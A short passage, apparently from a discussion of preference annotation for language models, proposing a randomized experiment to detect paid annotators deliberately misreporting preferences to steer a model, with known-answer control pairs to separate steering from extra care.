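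None of these studies measures how often paid annotators deliberately misreport their preferences to steer a model. A requester could test for this by telling some annotators, chosen at random, that their labels will shape a public chatbot and telling others that the labels are only for research. Both groups would receive the same pay and judge the same contested pairs. If the first group's choices were noticeably more one-sided, some of its members would probably be trying to influence the result, although the announcement might also make people more careful. Including some uncontested pairs with known answers would help distinguish steering from extra care.
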